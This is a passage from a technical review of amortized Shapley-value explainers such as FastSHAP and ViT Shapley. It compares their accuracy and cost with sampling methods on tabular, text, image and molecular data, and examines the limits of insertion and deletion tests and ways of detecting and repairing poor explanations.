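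The comparison may also have disadvantaged FastSHAP. FF-SHAP's labels, like the reference values, came from KernelSHAP applied to the original model, whereas FastSHAP normally learns from a surrogate. If Alkhatib and Boström kept that default, part of the gap comes from the difference between the two value functions. They did not run samplers at limited budgets, so their results don't show how many samples would match each explainer's accuracy. The results do show that accuracy varies a great deal between ordinary datasets. FastSHAP's correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.87 with the same type of model and the same training procedure, and a test on three or four datasets could easily miss that spread.

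### Text

Sampled estimates are less reliable for text than the tabular results suggest. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained two classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other labels sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a padding token replaces each hidden one.

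Yang and colleagues first ran each sampler five times on the same 500 texts, changing only the random seed. With 200 subsets per review, a common choice, two KernelSHAP runs on the Yelp data had an average Spearman correlation of 0.16, and their top five tokens had only about one in common. With 2,000 subsets, the overlap was still only two or three. Rankings became less stable as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. They attribute this instability to the fact that single words and short phrases can decide a label. A random subset is unlikely to contain any particular phrase in full, so the estimate depends heavily on which phrases the sampled subsets happen to include.

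On the Yelp data, KernelSHAP with 25 subsets had the smallest squared difference between runs of any setting, but its rank correlation was 0.04. The squared difference can be small even when the rankings disagree, if both runs give nearly every token an attribution close to zero.

Permutation sampling with 25 orderings was the most stable sampler on the Yelp data, so Yang and colleagues used it to label the training texts and to provide reference values. Their explainer is another BERT network, with a linear layer that turns each token's representation into an attribution. They had labels for 25,000 Yelp reviews and 9,815 MNLI pairs. All scores in the table are Spearman correlations. For the samplers, "between runs" compares different seeds on the same text, and for the explainer it compares networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

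| Method | Between runs, Yelp | Between runs, MNLI | With reference, Yelp | With reference, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 |
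| Amortized explainer | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |

Yang and colleagues write that their explainer is less accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets. In their results, this is true on MNLI, where the explainer's correlation with the reference values is 0.42 and KernelSHAP's is 0.60. On Yelp, the explainer's correlation is higher, at 0.61 against 0.51. The reference values are noisy, so even exact Shapley values would correlate with them at only about 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI, the square roots of the correlations between two runs of the reference method.

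Permutation sampling is the tougher comparison. One forward pass of the explainer was about as accurate as three orderings on Yelp, which reached a correlation of 0.60, and two on MNLI, which reached 0.41. Each ordering takes about one call per token, so three orderings take roughly 600 calls for a 200-token review. Yang and colleagues report a speedup of up to 60 times over KernelSHAP with 200 subsets, but KernelSHAP was less accurate than the explainer at that setting, so the speedup at equal accuracy is larger. Judging from the running times for 25 orderings, three orderings would take about 22 seconds per Yelp review and two about 10 seconds per MNLI pair, or roughly 440 and 200 times as long as the explainer.

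The squared errors in the same study are not usable. On Yelp, two independent estimates from 25 orderings each have a mean squared difference of 0.0066, and half of that, 0.0033, is the variance of the reference. An explainer's average squared error should therefore be at least 0.0033, since the reference noise adds to the explainer's own error. The reported figure for the amortized explainer is 0.0000045, more than 700 times lower. The most likely reason is that the explainer's errors were scaled or averaged differently from the samplers'. Yang and colleagues recommend rank correlation as the main measure.

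Unlike the image explainers, the text explainer was less accurate than the labels it was trained on. On Yelp, estimates from 25 orderings had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference, and the explainer trained on them reached 0.61. Two differences in the set-up may help explain why. The image explainer started from the weights of the classifier it was explaining, whereas the text explainer started from a general language model. The text results also come from unseen texts, while the best image results seem to come from training images. Yang and colleagues suggest another cause, that the explainer can miss important tokens that are rare in the training data. Label noise is an unlikely cause, because the text labels used about 25 calls per token, while the image labels used fewer than three per patch (512 calls for 196 patches). The number of training examples does not explain the result either,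 since the Yelp explainer had more than the image explainers did.

Their attempt to use FastSHAP on text went worse, with correlations of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. They blame memory limits, which allowed only small batches and 32 subsets per text. The number of subsets cannot be the whole reason, because Covert and colleagues also used 32 per training step and trained good explainers for images. Small batches, much longer inputs or too little training could each have contributed.

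A trained explainer always gives the same attributions for the same text, which Yang and colleagues present as an advantage over sampling. Repeatability is useful, but it also makes errors harder to notice. A second run with another seed will usually reveal a poor sampled estimate, whereas an explainer repeats its mistakes exactly. Retraining the explainer can expose some of them. Explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of 0.76 or 0.77, about as stable as the better samplers. When each explainer was trained on a different random tenth of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 on MNLI.

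The explainer can also serve as a starting point for sampling. Yang and colleagues average its output with the contributions from a few random orderings, counting it as one more ordering. (Their published pseudocode divides by the number of orderings instead of that number plus one. With two orderings, this makes the attributions 50% too large but doesn't change their ranks.) On Yelp, three orderings plus the explainer had a correlation of 0.69, the same as five orderings alone. Adding the explainer to five orderings raised the correlation by only 0.02 on either dataset. Since the explainer's output was about as accurate as two or three orderings, giving it two or three times the weight of a single ordering might have helped more.

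### Have better samplers lowered the exchange rate?

All of these exchange rates use samplers from 2021 or earlier, and samplers have improved since. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, begin by fitting a simple model $f$ to the value function on the sampled subsets. They choose a type of model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, such as a linear function or an ensemble of decision trees. Sampling then only has to estimate what $f$ gets wrong, because Shapley values are additive:

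$$\phi(v) = \phi(f) + \phi(v - f).$$

Suppose that $f$ recovers the toy model almost perfectly, as $0.9\,x_1x_2 + x_3$. The exact Shapley values of $f$ are (0.45, 0.45, 1), and the remainder is $0.1\,x_1x_2$. Correcting with the single ordering 1, 2, 3 adds (0, 0.1, 0) and gives (0.45, 0.55, 1), with a squared error of 0.005. Without $f$, the same ordering gives (0, 1, 1), with a squared error of 0.5. The actual method computes the correction with a sampler that uses each sampled subset for all features at once.

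Across eight datasets, Witter and colleagues report errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP at the same number of calls. The errors were also up to 3.4 times lower than those of Leverage SHAP, a recent refinement of KernelSHAP that draws its subsets with different probabilities. These gains come from the version that uses trees. The linear version does about as well as Leverage SHAP.

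KernelSHAP's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls, so reducing it by a factor of 6.5 takes about 6.5 times as many calls. If that ratio applied to the image classifier, the explainer's figure of 20,000 subsets would fall to about 3,100. The 20,000 calls come to about 100 per patch, which is within the range of 10 to 640 calls per feature that Witter and colleagues tested. But 6.5 is their best case, and achieving it on the image classifier would depend on how well decision trees can approximate a vision transformer's response to missing patches.

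The new method probably changes less for wide tabular data. The best sampler in the FastSHAP study matched the explainer with 200 to 500 calls, which is two to five per feature on the bankruptcy data and three to eight on the news data. Witter and colleagues did not test budgets that small, and they report that the tree version is less accurate than KernelSHAP at the low end of their range, because the trees have too few examples to learn from. Proxy SPEX, a related method that also fits boosted trees, beats KernelSHAP at up to five calls per feature. It would also have to beat permutation sampling with reversed orderings to reduce the number of calls needed to match the explainer on wide data.

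All these ratios compare one sampler with another. Applying them to an explainer assumes that the explainer stays the same, but better samplers can also supply better training labels. One version of the tree-based method fits $f$ on some subsets and corrects the fit on others, which makes its estimates unbiased and therefore suitable as labels. If the same subsets are used for both, the estimates are biased. Proxy SPEX is also biased, so either could cause the kind of failure that SGD-Shapley did. The benefit would also require more calls per label than Covert and colleagues needed. Their labels with the fewest calls used under three per patch, too few for the trees to help much.

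## Do insertion and deletion tests measure its accuracy?

Insertion and deletion tests measure accuracy only indirectly, by checking whether the features that an explanation ranks highest have a large effect on the model's output. Accurate Shapley values often do well on these tests, but a less accurate explanation can do better.

Researchers use insertion and deletion tests mainly on images, where reference values take a lot of computation. Deleting and then inserting 196 patches one at a time takes fewer than 400 classifier calls per image, compared with a million for reference values.

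### How the tests work

A deletion test removes features from the complete input one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. After each removal, the tester records the model's output. If the highest-ranked features are the ones the prediction depends on, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature hidden and reveals them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly instead.

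The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the share of features removed or revealed, from 0 to 1. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion. For the toy model $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the exact Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 1) rank feature 3 first. Deleting features 3, 1 and 2 in turn takes the output from 2 to 1, 0 and 0. Each deletion covers a third of the horizontal axis, and neighbouring outputs average 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the area is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

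Jethani and colleagues, who call the tests inclusion and exclusion, measure agreement instead of the raw output. They record which class the original classifier chooses for each image, remove the top-ranked patches, and check whether an evaluation model chooses the same class. The evaluation model is a separate network trained to imitate the classifier on images with missing patches. A deletion score of 0.42 means that the evaluation model chose the original class for 42% of the images, averaged over all levels of removal.

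### Scores on images

Jethani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows five of the eight methods they compared. GradCAM uses gradients inside the classifier to locate influential regions. CXPlain is another amortized explainer, but its attributions are not Shapley values.

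| Method | CIFAR-10, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | Imagenette, deletion | Imagenette, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP had the best deletion score on both datasets, although its lead over GradCAM on Imagenette was within the margin of error. KernelSHAP with the surrogate had the best insertion score on both. Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method, because no other method did well on both tests.

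On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP beat KernelSHAP with the surrogate by 0.12 on deletion but lost to it by 0.08 on insertion. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so if both tests favoured the closer estimate, the same method would have won both. At least one of the scores must therefore depend on something other than closeness to those values.

The location of the top patches may explain this. FastSHAP's attributions tend to cover the object, while KernelSHAP's are noisy and scattered. Removing a solid block of patches can remove the whole object, whereas revealing scattered patches shows a little of every part. Jethani and colleagues did not test this idea, but they found KernelSHAP's insertion score surprising given how noisy its explanations looked.

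They also trained FastSHAP on smaller shares of the Imagenette data. With 25% (about 2,400 images), it still beat most other methods by a large margin, and with 10% (about 950), it remained competitive. The attributions may have deteriorated more than the insertion and deletion scores did, because the scores change only when the order of the patches changes.

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) applied the FastSHAP loss to vision transformers and called the result ViT Shapley. They first fine-tuned the classifier on images with missing patches, then trained the explainer on the fine-tuned classifier's outputs. In their insertion and deletion tests, they recorded the probability of the true class. The table gives results for 1,000 Imagenette photographs and 1,000 images from MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. RISE averages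 the model's output over random masks that leave a given patch visible, and LRP traces the prediction backward through the network's layers.

| Method | Imagenette, deletion | Imagenette, insertion | MURA, deletion | MURA, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.551 | 0.900 |
| GradCAM | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.681 | 0.899 |
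| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

ViT Shapley had the best score in every column, but the random baseline in the last row shows how small its lead can be. Inserting patches in a random order already scores 0.951 on Imagenette, because the classifier can recognise most of these objects from a few patches. No method can beat that by as much as 0.05, and an insertion score of 0.97 is only about 0.02 better than random.

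GradCAM's results show how much the scores depend on the classifier. On Imagenette with a convolutional network, it nearly matched FastSHAP on deletion. With a vision transformer, it was barely better than random on deletion and worse than random on insertion.

In the ViT Shapley study, Covert and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, and found that one pass of the explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with roughly 120,000 model evaluations. That is more evaluations than one pass matched in any result in the previous section, and six times the 20,000 subsets in the 2024 experiments on stochastic amortization. More training may explain part of the difference. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley was trained for 100 passes over the training images, with 32 subsets per image in each pass. This took about 30 million subset evaluations, more than six times as many as the labels for the 2024 explainer.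 Insertion and deletion scores could not have produced the 120,000 figure, because they don't measure distance from the Shapley values.

### When a wrong ranking wins

Suppose the toy model is now $f = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$, again with hidden features set to 0 and the input (1, 1, 1). The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so feature 3 should come first. The table compares that order with two wrong ones.

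| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | 1.6, 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0, 0, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.60 |

Deleting feature 1 first gives a better deletion score than following the order of the exact Shapley values, which puts feature 3 first. Features 1 and 2 contribute only as a pair, so deleting either one removes their whole contribution of 1.0. The Shapley value splits that contribution equally, giving each feature 0.5, which is less than feature 3's 0.6. An explainer that reproduced the Shapley values perfectly would therefore score worse on this test than one that wrongly ranked feature 1 first.

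Insertion has the opposite weakness. If we replace the product with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, either feature is enough by itself. The Shapley values are still (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), but inserting feature 1 first raises the output by 1.0, so the wrong order 1, 3, 2 scores best. Photographs probably contain both kinds of interaction, with some patches that matter only together and others that duplicate one another.

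Using both tests removes much of the problem. Let $T$ be the $k$ top-ranked features. After $k$ steps, the insertion curve is at $v(T)$ and the deletion curve is at $v(N \setminus T)$. If features interact at most two at a time, the difference between the curves is

$$v(T) - v(N \setminus T) = 2\sum_{i \in T} \phi_i - \bigl(v(N) - v(\emptyset)\bigr).$$

To see why, suppose a pair of features adds $b$ when both are present. The pair contributes $b$ to the difference if both features are in $T$, zero if only one is, and $-b$ if neither is. Crediting each feature with $b/2$, as the Shapley value does, gives the same three results in the formula. The formula's last term doesn't depend on the ranking, so the difference is largest at every step when $T$ contains the features with the highest Shapley values. In the table, insertion area minus deletion area is 0.07 for the correct order, 0 for the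 second order and −0.07 for the third.

This is a good reason to want an explanation that does well on both tests, but the guarantee no longer holds when three features interact. For $x_1x_2x_3 + 0.4\,x_4$, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 0.4 for the fourth. The insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.05 for the correct order 4, 1, 2, 3, but 0.10 for the wrong order 1, 4, 2, 3. The formula also applies to the model's raw output, but Jethani and colleagues' main scores count only whether the top class stays the same.

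### Order, masked inputs and the evaluation network

The insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the attributions. For the modified toy model, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), (5, 5, 6) and (−2, −2, −1) all get the same scores. Additive efficient normalization can't change a score, so these tests could not have detected any accuracy lost by leaving it out of FastSHAP's image explainers.

Covert and colleagues added two tests that use the attributions themselves, sensitivity-n and faithfulness. Both correlate the attributions with the change in the prediction when subsets of patches are removed. Sensitivity-n uses subsets of a fixed size, while faithfulness uses subsets of all sizes. ViT Shapley had the highest faithfulness on both datasets, but its lead on Imagenette was small (0.711 against 0.705 for LRP).

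Another problem is that ordinary classifiers aren't trained on photographs with half their patches missing, so the output can fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. In the ViT Shapley experiments, most ways of hiding patches worked well when less than a quarter of the image was missing. As more patches were hidden, the predictions of classifiers without fine-tuning moved further from their full-image predictions.

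Training an evaluation model on masked images helps, but the choice of masks matters. Jethani and colleagues gave every subset of patches the same probability. With 196 patches, about 99.8% of subsets contain between 77 and 119 patches. The evaluation model was therefore almost never trained on images with only a few patches visible or only a few missing, yet the insertion and deletion curves run from 0 to 196 patches. Covert and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the number of visible patches uniformly from the whole range. Even then, random masks hide scattered patches, while a deletion test that follows a good explanation often removes a whole object at once.

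The evaluation network may also be too similar to the surrogate, the network that the explainer learned from. Jethani and colleagues trained the two in the same way, except for the mix of subsets. If both networks make the same mistake on masked images, an explanation that reproduces the mistake will get a good score. The similarity may also favour methods that use the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP's insertion score was 0.86 with the surrogate and 0.78 with hidden pixels set to zero, and part of that difference could come from the surrogate's similarity to the evaluation network.

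The main ViT Shapley tests evaluated the explainer with the same fine-tuned classifier that was used to train it. RISE had a further disadvantage because it hid patches by setting their pixels to zero, whereas the test made the classifier ignore them.

Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the Imagenette comparison with other evaluation networks, measuring accuracy as they deleted important patches. The ranking of the methods depended on how they built the network. With a separate network trained directly on masked images, ViT Shapley still came first. When they retrained a network on images with each method's chosen patches deleted, several other methods beat it. They think this happened because the shape and position of the missing patches can reveal the deleted object. When they also removed the network's information about where each patch was, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest drop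 in accuracy for small numbers of deleted patches.

### The case for using them anyway

A deletion test measures, on the model itself, whether a highlighted region drives the prediction. Someone checking an X-ray classifier may care more about that than about whether the region's Shapley value is 0.12 or 0.15. Even an exact Shapley explanation could be of little help to them if it spread credit thinly over dozens of redundant patches. Insertion and deletion tests also allow comparisons with methods such as GradCAM, which don't estimate Shapley values, and they expose explanations that are no better than a random order.

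These are reasons to think that the scores reflect something about a model's behaviour, but they don't establish that people find high-scoring explanations more useful. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) investigated this with eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they replace hidden features. They trained amortized explainers for every version on four public datasets and a private one of card payments. Then 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, with or without a chart of the four largest attributions, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of any explanation they had seen.

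The deletion test in this study tracked how quickly the model became uncertain as features were hidden. Setting hidden features to zero gave the best deletion score, 0.11. The version with the best insertion score, 0.95, takes replacement values only from cases where the model's output falls in a chosen range. Participants found both versions confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% and 32% below average, respectively. The version they found clearest, which draws each hidden feature's value independently from the data, tied for the worst insertion score, 0.75.

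Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no positive association in individual cases between the standard metrics and either clarity or confidence. No version reliably improved the participants' decisions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest effects. Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by 49% to 58% compared with no explanation. One possible reason for the mismatch is that participants saw only four features, while the tests go through all of them.

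The study also measured how well the explainers reproduced long KernelSHAP runs. The conditional explainer matched its reference on the most important feature in 63% of cases, compared with 82% for the version with independent replacements. Yet both had deletion scores of 0.16, and their insertion scores were 0.77 and 0.75, respectively. This only suggests that the tests can miss differences in accuracy, because the two versions have different correct answers and the results varied between datasets. The largest increases in confidence came from the two versions with the least accurate explainers, the conditional one and a counterfactual one that matched its reference on the top feature in 53% of cases. But the participants never compared accurate and inaccurate explanations of the same version, so the study can't show whether greater accuracy would have helped them.

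### When the true attribution is known

Someone who builds a model by hand knows which features matter without having to infer them. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks, which process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, and made no errors on millions of test molecules. An explanation's score is the probability that it ranks a random atom in the motif above a random atom outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

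For these networks, Matuszek and colleagues prove that the true motif gets the best possible result on one-step versions of both tests, which remove all the atoms in an explanation or keep only those atoms. But an incomplete or badly ranked explanation can also get a perfect result on one of the full tests. Suppose a motif has ten atoms and occurs once in a molecule. Removing any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0, so an explanation that ranks one motif atom first and the other nine last gets a perfect deletion curve. An insertion test would reveal the error, because the output stays at 0 until all ten atoms are present. If the molecule contains two copies of the motif, an explanation that leaves out one copy can get a perfect insertion curve, but a deletion test would reveal the omission.

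Scored against the true motif, a permutation sampler for Shapley values averaged 0.989 on networks with one of the two output designs, but it was still imperfect on many molecules. For one large motif, it ranked every atom correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules, and drawing more samples improved its results.

The benchmark's learned explainer, PGExplainer, averaged only 0.536. Like an amortized Shapley explainer, it is a network trained across many inputs, but it doesn't predict Shapley values. It scores each bond in a molecule using the explained network's final representations of the bond's two atoms. In these hand-built networks, most of those representations are all zeros, so PGExplainer can't distinguish many relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. An explainer that takes the input itself, as FastSHAP does, would not have this limitation.

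PGExplainer's average score rounded to 1.000 on one motif, a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. But it had learned a shortcut. It relied on the hydrogen and the double bond, not the other bond, which such carbons almost always have. It therefore gave credit to formyl anions, which lack that bond. An amortized Shapley explainer could learn a similar shortcut and still have an excellent average score, although WOMBAT did not test one. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a leaderboard because it shows that a failure can happen but not how common it is in trained models.

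Knowing a network's rule isn't always enough to infer the correct Shapley values. Matuszek and colleagues built another network that detects fluorine and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. It represents both oxygen and hidden atoms as rows of zeros, so hiding the oxygen changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero, even though the rule requires it. The permutation sampler averaged 0.65 on this network, and exact Shapley values would also have lost points for assigning the oxygen zero.

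## Which inputs get bad explanations, and can they be spotted?

Inputs that are rare in the training data are the most likely to get bad explanations, because the explainer has few similar examples to learn from. Several methods can group explanations by how likely they are to be accurate, but none can guarantee that a particular explanation is accurate.

### How a low average hides bad explanations

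Both ways of training an amortized explainer minimize an average over the training inputs, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data supplies only 1% of the loss terms. Suppose 99% of inputs resemble the toy input and get the explanation (0.45, 0.55, 1), with a squared error of 0.005. The remaining 1% have the same Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 1), but get (0, 1, 1), with a squared error of 0.5. The average error is only about 0.010, although one explanation in a hundred has 100 times the squared error of the rest. Eliminating the error on either group would lower the average by about 0.005, so minimizing the average does not prioritize the rare inputs.

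The network also has fewer examples similar to a rare input, so it averages out less of the noise in its labels. If each label in the toy model comes from a single ordering, the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of $0.5/n$, which is 0.0005 with a thousand similar inputs and 0.25 with two.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem about such hidden errors in simplified models that stand in for the original, and the arithmetic also applies to amortized explainers. Suppose the simplified model's average loss is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the original's, but its loss is higher by $\delta$ in a small region. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight in the average moves to that region, the excess loss becomes at least $\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.5$, moving a tenth of the weight gives an excess of at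 least 0.04. The weight can move even if the data stay the same, because people may ask for explanations of surprising predictions more often than of routine ones.

### Finding the risky half

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to identify bad amortized explanations and repair them by sampling. One of their examples is a Yelp review that calls a pizza better than most chain pizza but "not amazing on the cheese". The classifier labelled the review negative. A long KernelSHAP run attributed this to "not amazing", but the amortized explainer missed those words and highlighted "Better than". The amortized explanation's squared error was 0.31, almost three times the average for Yelp reviews.

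The experiments used 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets. Adult contains census records with 12 features, and this version of News has 58 features. The other two datasets are text, with reviews in Yelp and passages labelled toxic or harmless in Toxigen. Half of the inputs from each dataset were used to train the explainers, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. The training labels came from permutation sampling with 12 orderings.

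A warning signal estimates how bad the amortized explanation for each input is likely to be. The user chooses the coverage, which is the share of inputs whose amortized explanations the method accepts without further sampling. The method then uses the calibration data to set a cutoff for the signal. At 50% coverage, it accepts the explanations for the half of the inputs with the lowest signals.

The table shows the average squared error over all inputs and the upper bound that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report for the accepted half. We can calculate the last column from these two figures. For example, the average over all Adult inputs is 0.014 and the accepted half averages at most 0.003, so the other half averages at least $2 \times 0.014 - 0.003 = 0.025$.

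| Dataset | All inputs | Accepted half, at most | Other half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the rejected half has at least eight times the error of the accepted half. On News the ratio could be as low as 1.6, so rejecting half of the inputs may achieve little. The bounds apply to the average error of the accepted half, which can still contain some very bad explanations. The cutoff also depends on the share of inputs to accept rather than on a tolerable error, so 50% coverage would accept half of the explanations even if all were poor.

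Part of the error on text probably comes from the reference values, which were KernelSHAP estimates with 8,192 model calls per text. Yang and colleagues' runs of about that length still gave noticeably different values on Yelp reviews. The explainers were also weak. The Yelp explainer was a linear regression on the language model's token representations, trained on 2,000 reviews, and its average rank correlation with the reference was about 0.2. The explainer that Yang and colleagues trained on 25,000 reviews reached 0.61, although against a different reference. The errors that remain with a better explainer may be harder to predict.

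### Two warning signals

One signal of a bad explanation is disagreement between explainers trained with different random seeds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained the explainer 20 times, each with a different seed, computed the variance of each feature's 20 attributions, and averaged it over the features. A large average means that the explanation depends heavily on the seed.

The networks can also all give the same wrong answer. Suppose a rare input has only one similar training example, whose single-ordering label happened to be (0, 1, 1). If all 20 networks output that label for the rare input, their disagreement will be zero even though the squared error is 0.5.

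The other signal comes from an error predictor, a small network that predicts the error directly. Its training target is the squared distance between the amortized explanation and a sampled estimate with 12 orderings, so the target includes the sampler's noise. For the toy explanation (0.45, 0.55, 1), the true squared error is 0.005 and the variance of 12 orderings is 0.042, so about 90% of the average target is noise. The error predictor can therefore flag an input because sampling is unreliable there, which is a poor reason to recompute its explanation by sampling. Multiplying the amortized explanation's differences from two independent sampled estimates, as in the correction for noisy reference values, would remove the noise from the target on average. The error predictor also learned from the same inputs as the explainer, whose errors may be larger on inputs it has not seen.

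Despite these weaknesses, both signals separated better explanations from worse ones on the text and tabular data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared them with an oracle that sorts the test inputs by their measured error, which gives the best possible result at any coverage. The error predictor nearly matched the oracle on the two text datasets. On the tabular data, neither signal came as close.

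Explanations with low squared error did not always rank features accurately. Others had high squared error but also high rank correlation, so even the oracle did not always reject the worst rankings first. If users care mainly about the ranking, the error predictor could learn to predict rank correlation instead.

### Blending the explainer with a sampler

For a rejected input, Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine the amortized explanation $A$ with a sampled estimate $M$:

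$$\hat\phi = \lambda A + (1-\lambda) M.$$

The weight $\lambda$ should be large when the explainer is more accurate than the sampler. If $E$ is the explainer's squared error, $V$ is the sampler's variance and the sampler is unbiased, the best weight is $\lambda = V/(E+V)$, which gives the blend an expected squared error of $EV/(E+V)$. In the toy model, the sampler has a variance of 0.05 with ten orderings. For the explanation (0.45, 0.55, 1), which has a squared error of 0.005, the best weight is 0.91 and the blend's expected squared error is 0.0045. For (0.9, 0.1, 1), which has a squared error of 0.32, the best weight is 0.14 and the blend's expected squared error is 0.043. In both cases, the blend is at least slightly more accurate than the explainer or the sampler alone.

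Nobody knows $E$ for a new input, so the method groups calibration inputs with similar warning signals and computes one weight per group. This requires a second sampled estimate, $M'$, for each calibration input:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum (M - M')\cdot(M - A)}{\sum \|A - M\|^2}.$$

If the two estimates are unbiased and independent, each term in the numerator averages $V$ and each term in the denominator averages $E + V$, so the ratio approaches the best weight as the noise in $M'$ averages out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the weight is close to the best one when $M'$ is close to the reference values and the group is large, but the independence of $M$ and $M'$ matters more than the precision of $M'$. If both used the same orderings, the numerator would be zero and the explainer would get no weight.

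Estimating the weight from calibration data improves on the fixed weight that Yang and colleagues used, which is best only if the explainer is exactly as accurate as a single ordering.

On Adult and Yelp, the sampler was more accurate than the explainer, and a blend of the two was more accurate than either. On News and Toxigen, the sampler was less accurate than the explainer, so replacing amortized explanations with sampled ones increased the error, but blending them still reduced it. The News result is unsurprising because the sampler was KernelSHAP with 32 subsets, too few to determine 58 attributions. On Toxigen, the sampler was permutation sampling with 12 orderings, the same method that produced the training labels, so the explainer was more accurate on average than the labels it learned from.

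Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured the worst explanations separately. Blending for only 20% of inputs lowered the squared error of these explanations and raised their rank correlation on all four datasets. On Yelp, the worst 4% of explanations after blending had a better rank correlation than the worst 10% before it. Yelp's average rank correlation rose from 0.2 to more than 0.3. If this average covers all the reviews, the blended fifth gained about 0.5 on average, which suggests that the warning signal flagged explanations that could be improved a lot.

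Another way to use a rough answer is to estimate its error by sampling and correct for it. Witter and colleagues do this with a model fitted to the value function. Their method gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every subset, however poor the fitted model is. Adding permutation-sampled corrections to an amortized explanation would not help, because the explanation cancels out. For the toy explanation (0.9, 0.1, 1), the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives contributions of (0, 1, 1) and therefore corrections of (−0.9, 0.9, 0). Adding these to the explanation gives (0, 1, 1) again, which is just the sampled estimate. Blending reduces the variance by giving the sampled estimate less weight, so it keeps part of the explainer's error.

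### Inputs at the edge of the data

Sampling does not fix every bad explanation. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, studied conditional Shapley values, which require estimating the value function from data. He simulated 1,000 training rows with eight correlated features and fitted a smooth regression model with interactions. Because he knew how the data were generated, he could compute the true Shapley values for 250 test inputs to any precision.

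Olsen compared six classes of methods for estimating the value function. The methods either assume independent features, average over similar rows, assume a distribution such as the Gaussian, generate replacement values with a learned model, fit a separate regression for each subset, or fit one surrogate regression for all subsets. None was an amortized explainer. The surrogate regression learns across many inputs, but it predicts the value function rather than the Shapley values.

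The same test inputs had large errors under all the methods, and errors were largest farthest from the centre of the training data, where there are few training rows from which to learn how the features depend on one another. Methods that correctly assumed a Gaussian distribution had smaller errors, but even these were less accurate at the edge. Olsen found similar results in his other simulations, but notes that distance from the centre is a poor measure for data with several clusters.

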